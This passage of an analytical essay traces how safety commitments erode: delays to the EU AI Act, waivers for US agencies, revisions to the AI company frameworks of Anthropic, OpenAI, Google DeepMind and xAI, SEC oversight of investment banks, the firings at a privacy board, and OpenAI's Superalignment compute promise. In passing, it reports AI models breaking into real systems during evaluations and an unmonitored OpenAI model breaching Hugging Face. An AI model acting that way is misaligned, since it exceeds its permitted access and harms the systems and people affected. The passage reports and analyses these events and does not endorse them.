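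In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026, less than three months before the first deadline. Under their agreement, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the first group, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

The effects can last longer than that, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the date also moves the cut-off for this exemption. A company that starts selling a hiring system in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but under the new one it may never have to, provided it does not significantly change the design. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however,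 must comply by 2030 in any case.

The Commission had a practical reason for the delay. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the rules had started on time, companies could for a time have had duties but no agreed way to meet them.

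This was an open amendment, and it left the duties largely intact. The negotiators also set a fixed starting date, which improved on the Commission's original idea of linking the date to the availability of standards, with a final deadline in case they were late. A fixed date is easier to defend because anyone who wants a further delay has to ask for it publicly. If the EU postpones the duties again in 2027, the argument that it is only waiting for standards will be much less convincing.

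### Waivers for American agencies

In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for AI systems that affect people's safety or rights, and to stop using any system that didn't have them by 1 December. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept much of its structure. The new memo gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

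Both versions let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer has to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must report their waivers to the budget office and publish summaries.

No government-wide total of waivers under the 2025 memo appears to be public. In the first round, extensions seem to have mattered more than waivers. By the original deadline in December 2024, the budget office had given agencies up to another year for roughly 200 uses of AI. An extension is easier to justify than a waiver because the agency only has to explain why it needs more time.

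Agencies can avoid the 2025 memo's requirements without a waiver, so a low number of waivers wouldn't prove that they were complying. The memo exempts small pilot projects that meet certain conditions. An agency can also decide that a particular system isn't high-impact, even if its use is on the memo's list of presumed high-impact uses.

The chief AI officers have a conflict of interest too, since the White House also expects them to promote AI within their agencies. Boeing's authorized representatives had a similar conflict because they judged their own employer's work. The 2020 aviation law gave those representatives direct contact with FAA advisers and some protection from their managers. Under the AI memo, the budget office receives reports on waivers that officers have already granted, so it can question a decision only after the agency has dropped the safeguard.

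## Rewriting a company's safety policy from version to version

An AI company can drop a safeguard it wrote for itself by publishing a new version of the document, whereas a federal agency has to write a waiver. The title usually stays the same, so people who know the policy by name may not notice that a promise has been removed, or that the company now only aims to do what it once said it would do.

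Most edits to a safety policy are easy to defend individually. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that language models had been little more than chat interfaces when it wrote the first version. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, so an unrevised policy would have been outdated. Whether the revisions weakened the policy depends on what each version requires the company to do when a model becomes dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready.

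### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first version took effect on 19 September 2023, before any other AI company had published a policy of this kind. It consisted largely of promises that if a model could do certain dangerous things, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and numbered them. It designed ASL-3 partly to stop people with modest resources and skills from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

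Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. It summed up the policy as a promise to the public not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, Anthropic broadened this exception in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it promised to work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required something close to a world emergency, only a less careful rival, which any competitive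 industry is likely to contain.

Anthropic also loosened its testing schedule in version 2.0, released in October 2024, according to the revision log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not have to rush. This halved the minimum frequency of testing just after the company had missed a deadline, at a time when models were improving quickly. However, the breach was tiny, Anthropic reported it openly, and slower tests may well be better.

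Version 2.1, in March 2025, mostly added detail. Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could help governments' weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

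The next revision, on 14 May 2025, changed one footnote about the ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to protect a model's weights from theft. Until then, the only thieves the standard did not cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people inside the company who were working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

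Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have concluded that no AI company could stop such insiders. There is no public evidence that it would have failed the old standard. But Anthropic changed the standard just before it first applied, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the original wording would have delayed a release. Anthropic could have addressed any suspicion by publishing an assessment against both the old footnote and the new one.

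### What version 3.0 took out

Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned several of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It said it would "strive to advance" these recommendations but did not promise to follow them alone.

| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
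|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Anthropic pauses | No commitment to pause |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic adopts stronger ones only if others do or it has a clear lead |
| Governments may try to steal model weights | Anthropic commits to stronger security at higher levels | Anthropic recommends stronger security to the industry |
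| A model can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic explains how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No threshold at this level |

Both versions of the policy were conditional on what competitors did, but the default changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and had to invoke a clause to weaken them, which would have been embarrassing. It now starts from weaker safeguards and can keep them without invoking a clause. Even if both versions led to the same safeguards, invoking the clause would have given critics a specific decision to attack.

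The policy's scope also narrowed. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories and dropped references to cyber operations, without explaining either change. Cyber operations had only ever been a capability under "active assessment", not a full category. Still, their removal soon looked badly timed, because by August Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, as Axios reported.

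The most revealing change was to the AI research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling out that level was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a single one that matched how Anthropic had previously measured the higher level, AI R&D-5. To reach it, a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

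If a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic removed this requirement just as it was losing the ability to say that its models were below the threshold. But it still did some of the work. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model was below the threshold.

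In April, version 3.1 settled an ambiguity in the new threshold. Doubling the rate of progress could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic chose the second meaning and said that the change did not significantly affect the substance. It could matter a good deal, because research also needs computing power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

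progress = √(research labour × computing power)

If AI doubles every researcher's productivity and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Researchers would have to become four times as productive for the pace of progress to double. Under these assumptions, a company whose researchers had become three times as productive would have passed the threshold if it means doubling researchers' productivity, but not if it means doubling the pace of progress.

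### What Anthropic added

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It committed unconditionally to its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also committed to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are clearly more effective at a similar cost.

The new Risk Reports cover more than the documents companies usually publish with a new model. They include models that Anthropic uses only internally if these could pose significant extra risk, and they assess both the overall danger and how much Anthropic adds to it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on how the policy changed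 since the previous report, including both revised thresholds, so the edits are much easier to follow.

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable". Anthropic reserves that phrase for models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. None of its models met that condition in February, although Anthropic was already running trial reviews. In April, two months after the rewrite, version 3.2 improved the policy by giving the Trust the power to request a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

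The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces many of Anthropic's old promises about future safeguards. Anthropic sets the roadmap's goals and judges whether it has met them, so their value depends on how they are worded. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic met it by starting the projects, then set more detailed goals for them.

In a second, more demanding goal, Anthropic promised to build an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it had run since April. An outsider could in principle check that comparison.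 Anthropic also keeps the original wording of finished and revised goals on a public page, so anyone can see whether it has made a goal easier.

### The argument over the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says he wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, and hoped governments would later turn the best practices into law. In his account, a voluntary pause was never the main purpose.

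Karnofsky thinks the policy worked when it set a difficult but achievable target. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to get them running. He doubts that this would have happened without the policy. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within about two years, models would reach the thresholds that required protecting model weights from foreign governments. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

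The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since the admission could have triggered a pause. This incentive was strong because the tests were unclear. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the trials finish.

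Karnofsky's last argument was political. He expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist while its rivals gained investors and staff. He thought a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he could not see how to specify them reliably in advance.

Many people who followed AI safety had understood the policy as binding. One critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold the company to account. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, though he had seen few concrete examples of plans that depended on it. He also pointed out that the original proposals for such policies had recommended an escape clause.

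The critics' best argument was that if a company can delete a commitment when it becomes expensive, whether it pauses depends on whether its leaders want to. On that view, version 1.0 was a statement of intentions from the beginning. The same would be true of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, which Anthropic can also remove.

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but were giving their own views, disliked the change at first. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They changed their minds after comparing Anthropic's options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise but then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding; or drop the promise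 and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that nobody would follow in practice.

That conclusion assumes that Anthropic would never have paused. The assumption was reasonable in February 2026, but by the end of the year both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back training or releases for safety reasons. Those delays lasted weeks, and Karnofsky was arguing against one that might last years, so they don't refute him. But they suggest that Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as a pause of a fixed length followed by a public decision. Williams and Freund themselves thought Anthropic had given up more than it needed to. They suggested minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or required board approval for any release above a certain level of capability.

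### When the promise lost its force

Version 3.0 was mainly a displacement, because Anthropic openly removed one rule and introduced others, giving a date and reasons. It wasn't a hollowing out, which requires the old text to stay in place.

If any revision made the pause commitment ineffective, it was version 2.0. From October 2024, the main text still contained the promise, but a footnote let Anthropic escape it in circumstances that were quite likely to arise. Readers went on treating the promise as firm for 16 months. On this reading, Anthropic admitted in 2026 to a weakness it had written into the policy in 2024. However, it never invoked the footnote, and the promise probably still had some force because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation.

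According to Anthropic and Karnofsky, the policy did lead to the ASL-3 safeguards, which remain in use. The case that a commitment lost its effect is strongest for the AI research threshold. It stayed in the policy, but while a model was close to reaching it, Anthropic raised it and attached a weaker duty to it.

On 2 November 2026, in documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might be about to reach that threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy. Eight days later it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress. In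 a document dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting for proof before announcing that the threshold had been crossed. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would be more candid once being candid no longer triggered a pause. But the consequence in version 3.0 was mild, as Anthropic had committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap at this threshold.

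Anthropic went further that month. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security first, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In September, seven months after the company dropped its pause commitment, Dario Amodei had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

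So Anthropic held back when its policy no longer required it to, an option version 3.1 had expressly kept open. A voluntary delay can last as long as a compulsory one, but outsiders have less to check it against. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described his company's recent measures as first steps that he hoped "to formalize over time", and he still called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". Until Anthropic formalises those measures, its leaders can end the delay without breaking any promise.

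### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The first had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the second kept only High and Critical. Little depended directly on the lower two, since every good model was at least Medium in something and OpenAI was willing to release Medium models. Mowshowitz still wanted to keep them because they let readers follow a model's progress towards danger.

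OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category in the second version, on the grounds that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the first version had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The subject returned in May 2026, when OpenAI wrote a separate policy to comply with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risk categories. A company can remove a risk more easily from a voluntary policy than from one that a regulator expects to see.

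Commentators paid most attention to the new competitor clause. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

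Requiring public acknowledgement is valuable because it makes quiet use of the clause a breach. The requirement not to increase the overall danger is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that the company with the lowest standards in the industry releases a model that creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that this allows five other companies to relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully describe its addition as small compared with the existing risk, but together they double that risk.

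OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. A different gap in the framework mattered more when OpenAI's unreleased model Astra approached the Critical threshold for hacking in August 2026. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Apart from the duty to pause, OpenAI therefore had to design its response when the model already existed.

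OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the framework. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one and covers training as well as release. There was good reason to cover training, because a policy that concentrates on release does little about a model that causes harm before it is released. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist admitted in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

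OpenAI's description of the framework had also become softer. In April 2025 it wrote flatly that "we do not deploy" models with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. In an August 2026 blog post, it wrote that it had created the framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and then planning what to do. That sentence doesn't change the policy, but it is worth checking which description the next version of the framework resembles.

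No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards for its release, still under the existing framework. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards at each stage from research to public release and covers much of what the rewrite was supposed to bring together. But describing current practice does not commit a company to it, since the company can change what it does and later publish a new account.

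The delay may mean only that OpenAI is being careful, and it did promise to involve outside organisations. Meanwhile, it is working under a document it considers out of date. The new text will show whether OpenAI writes the narrow reading it defended in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute into the policy. If it does, it should ideally publish a marked-up copy that shows the old sentence beside the new one and gives the reason for the change. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most of its revisions.

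### Two outside assessments

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on evidence that the institute's staff gather. The Summer 2026 edition found that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, which makes Anthropic's retreat part of a wider pattern. Weakening a pledge is very different from voiding it, though, because critics can still quote the promise of a company that has only added a competitor clause.

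The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. In November 2026 it publicly condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). An organisation that wants AI companies to stop is likely to weigh pause pledges heavily and describe their loss in strong words. This is a reason to be careful with the grades, which involve judgement. It matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare two published versions of a policy, and Anthropic confirms that it made the largest of these changes.

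SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent of the maximum, with a median of 18 per cent.

SaferAI's comparison of successive versions is better evidence that a framework has been weakened than a low score is, since a framework with a low score may have been weak from the start. SaferAI documented edits at Google DeepMind and xAI and found that companies had weakened their frameworks without stating reasons.

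In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The second version, from February 2025, dropped those intervals and added a warning that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This clause is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not promise to announce when it was relying on it. The second version also added a section on models that might deceive their operators, so a reader who looked only at the new material would have seen an improvement.

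xAI's first text was a draft, published in February 2025, that applied only to future models the company was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three months and took six. Missing that deadline had no formal consequence, and for those extra months xAI had no finished policy that anyone could accuse it of breaking.

Unexplained edits are worse than explained ones, even when the new wording is the same. If Anthropic gives a reason for dropping a promise, critics can evaluate that reason and revisit it when circumstances change. After Amodei's recent delays, for example, it is fair to ask again whether a promise to pause was as unrealistic as Anthropic claimed. Critics can't do this when a testing schedule is removed without explanation.

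SaferAI cautions that a framework's text may not reflect what the company does. A company may test more often than it promises, or ignore an admirable policy. Scoring the text can reward the wrong behaviour, because a company may score higher by leaving in a promise it will not keep than by honestly deleting it. A company could also dismiss the people who carry out its framework and, if the text did not change, receive the same score.

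## Withholding the staff, money and members that oversight needs

A safety framework has no effect once a company has dismissed the people who carry it out. Governments can also disable an agency by leaving its seats empty, holding back its money or letting the firms it oversees withhold information.

Withholding differs from drift in that someone who controls a resource the rule needs does not supply it. A frozen budget can be either. If an inspectorate keeps 20 staff while the number of firms it inspects triples, its oversight has drifted. But if its director asked for 40 more people and a minister refused, the minister withheld them. Mahoney and Thelen's broader definition of drift would probably cover both cases, but a refusal can be traced to a person and usually to a date.

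Defenders of a safeguard find withholding hard to stop, because a veto can't make a president nominate somebody or a finance ministry release money.

### The SEC and five investment banks

In the early 2000s, nobody supervised the largest American investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their securities-dealing subsidiaries, but no law required the parent companies to measure their capital or keep enough cash available across the group, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox explained in May 2008.

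In 2004 the agency tried to fill this gap with a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. A bank that joined let the SEC supervise the entire group. In return, its securities subsidiary could calculate its capital with mathematical models instead of the standard ratios. Banks also joined because European rules could restrict their operations in Europe unless an American regulator supervised the group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley signed up.

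In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. Senator Charles Grassley then asked the SEC's inspector general to examine how the agency had supervised the bank. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that about 13 people monitored the five banks, which together had more than $4 trillion in assets at the end of 2007, or over $300 billion for each monitor. Another seven people were responsible for inspections, and their office had no head.

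In March 2007 Cox had moved these inspections from a separate SEC office to the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme. Over the next 18 months the division completed none, although it had three under way. The SEC had also approved four of the five banks for the programme before it finished inspecting them.

The monitors did notice problems at Bear Stearns, as the auditors found when they went through the division's files.

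| What the division knew about Bear Stearns | What it did |
|---|---|
| Its mortgage securities exceeded the bank's own internal limits | Made no effort to limit them |
| It had borrowed heavily relative to its capital | Made no effort to have it borrow less |
| Its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked mortgage expertise and worked close to the traders | Missed chances to press the bank to fix this |
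| Two of its hedge funds had collapsed in June 2007, raising questions about how its managers handled a crisis | Did not reassess the bank's plan for communicating in a crisis |

Bear Stearns collapsed even though it complied with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The auditors did not set out to explain the collapse, and they did not claim that weak supervision had caused it.

In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) blamed the programme's design, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could leave whenever they liked. He traced the auditors' main findings to the lack of any law that let the SEC regulate these banking groups.

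The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone at Bear Stearns about critical points, that their outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff, and that they had treated informal notes as settled views. It also argued that the programme had been stricter than international standards required, comparing it to a ten-foot levee, built where the standards called for eight feet, that faced a fifteen-foot storm surge.

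The SEC Office of Inspector General replied that its auditors had talked with the division's managers weekly, and sometimes daily, for five months. They had also sent two drafts for comment and two sets of written questions, which the division never answered. Despite its complaints, the division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, including one to fill critical vacancies and set deadlines for inspections.

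The division's reply also makes Cox's explanation harder to accept. The division said it had always believed it had broad authority to make a bank raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. If so, a lack of legal power doesn't explain why it left Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings alone. Cox still had a point, since a regulator will hesitate to use a power that the bank can escape by leaving. The division admitted this created tension when it wanted stricter requirements. But neither weak legal power nor the bank's freedom to leave accounts for 18 months without a finished inspection, which looks much more like a shortage of staff and deadlines.

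More staff might not have changed the outcome, because the monitors had seen the main warnings and a larger team might have filed them in the same way. The auditors also did not find that anyone had kept the programme small to weaken it. Cox moved the inspections after Congress's audit office criticised the SEC for dividing responsibility unclearly, and all four of his fellow commissioners supported the move. The reorganisation was sensible, but it left the banks without a completed inspection for a year and a half.

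By the end of September 2008, the programme had few firms left to supervise. Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox announced that the programme was ending.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how an agency can lose its function in a few days. The *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes it as an "independent, nonpartisan board of experts" that analyses and reports on the government's counterterrorism work. It can't order an intelligence agency to stop anything, so its influence depends on what it investigates and publishes.

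The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House official emailed two of its Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused and Trump removed them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) lists the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, as a third Democrat he fired. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes her departure as already planned. The three departures left one Republican member. With Franklin gone, removing either LeBlanc or Felten would have left the board without a quorum.

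The board could no longer open or close a project, though The Record notes that its staff could continue work that members had already approved. An existing investigation could therefore go on indefinitely without a formal conclusion. The board also could not open an investigation into any new surveillance programme that an intelligence agency started.

Other safeguards depended on a working board. In July 2023 the European Commission allowed companies to send personal data to the United States under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Its decision relied partly on the board, which was expected to review whether intelligence agencies followed new limits on surveillance and whether the complaints process for Europeans worked. A European court upheld the decision in September 2025, but it based its ruling on the situation in 2023, when the board had a quorum. Congress also lost a source of advice.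 In 2023 the board had published a long report on Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, while legislators were deciding whether to renew it.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, alleging that the "sole purpose and sole result" of their removal would be to deny the board a quorum. In May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled their removal unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order on 1 July. It thought the government would probably win, because the statute does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members.

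The D.C. Circuit then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported. In late June 2026 the justices decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in the president's favour. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarises the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

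The privacy board case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the two former members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered removals at "two obscure government boards", probably including the privacy board. The former members' chances look poor. Their best remaining argument may be that a board that only reviews and reports exercises too little executive power for *Slaughter* to apply.

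Even if Felten and LeBlanc win, the delay means only LeBlanc would now return to the board. Felten's term had expired, and Walton's order allowed him to serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and a single colleague would not make a quorum.

An empty board does not by itself prove bad intent. This board had gone years without a quorum before, when presidents were slow to nominate members and the Senate was slow to confirm them. But in 2025 it had a quorum until the president, who oversees the agencies it reviews, removed members.

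### OpenAI's promise of computing power

AI safety researchers need computing power as well as salaries. Many of their experiments involve training or running large models, and an AI company has to choose whether to use its chips for those experiments or for new products.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

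Ten months later both leaders resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team as a separate unit and told Bloomberg it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

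The sources were anonymous. The four years had also barely begun, so OpenAI could still have delivered most of the computing power later. But Leike's public statement supports the central complaint, and the team no longer exists, so it can't receive the computing power OpenAI promised it.

That summer, several senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company answered that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it called the new team OpenAI's main research bet and said that many other teams were expected to contribute. However, it also described the work as an addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI counts those efforts too, the promise becomes much easier to keep. On that reading, OpenAI first failed to supply what it had promised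 and then broadened the promise.

The difference matters more as safety measures for products grow. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for Astra, for example, takes a lot of computing power. It is valuable, but under the wider reading it could count towards the 20 per cent even though it is not research into controlling future systems.

Even if OpenAI had given its Superalignment team all the computing power it promised, the team's share of the company's total would have been smaller over time than many people assumed, because the promise was for a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units and so owed the team 20 over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 25 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth.

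| Year | Company's total use (invented) | Due to the safety effort | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 6.7 per cent |
| 3 | 225 | 5 | 2.2 per cent |
| 4 | 675 | 5 | 0.7 per cent |

This part of the problem is drift, and it was foreseeable in 2023. Promising 20 per cent of each year's computing power would have avoided it, but at a far higher cost. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it delivered under either reading of its promise.

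### What the public institutes have to work with

Government testers also depend on AI companies for access to the models. In April 2024, six months after AI companies agreed at a summit to testing before release, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. The institute had money and skilled staff at the time, but the companies controlled what it could examine.

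Access then improved. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, though neither institute could have compelled the companies to cooperate.

Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, whereas Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The British figure was start-up funding for more than one year, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap was still large. Ministers changed the British institute's name and emphasis but kept funding it, and by 2025 its annual budget was about £66 million. By that December it had tested more than 30 advanced models, and its 2026 work on unsanctioned actions by AI models is further evidence that it still functions.

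The American institute's position is less secure. Its first director left in February 2025, and news of planned layoffs at its parent agency the same month led many people to expect deep cuts. It survived under its new name, and its 2026 agreements to test models from three more companies give it more work but not necessarily more staff. Since the institute doesn't publish most of its results on American models, outsiders can't tell how many it examines or how thoroughly.

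The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. When the Commission set out the office's structure in May 2024, it said the office would employ more than 140 people. In 2025 the office reported having more than 125, a modest shortfall. But only part of this staff works on oversight, because some units instead fund research and encourage European companies to use AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the office additional work, including supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

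Headcount is a poor measure of how much oversight any of these bodies can do unless it is reported with the number of models awaiting review. A dozen specialists with full access to a model might learn more about it than a hundred who receive it two days before release.

### When resources move for good reasons

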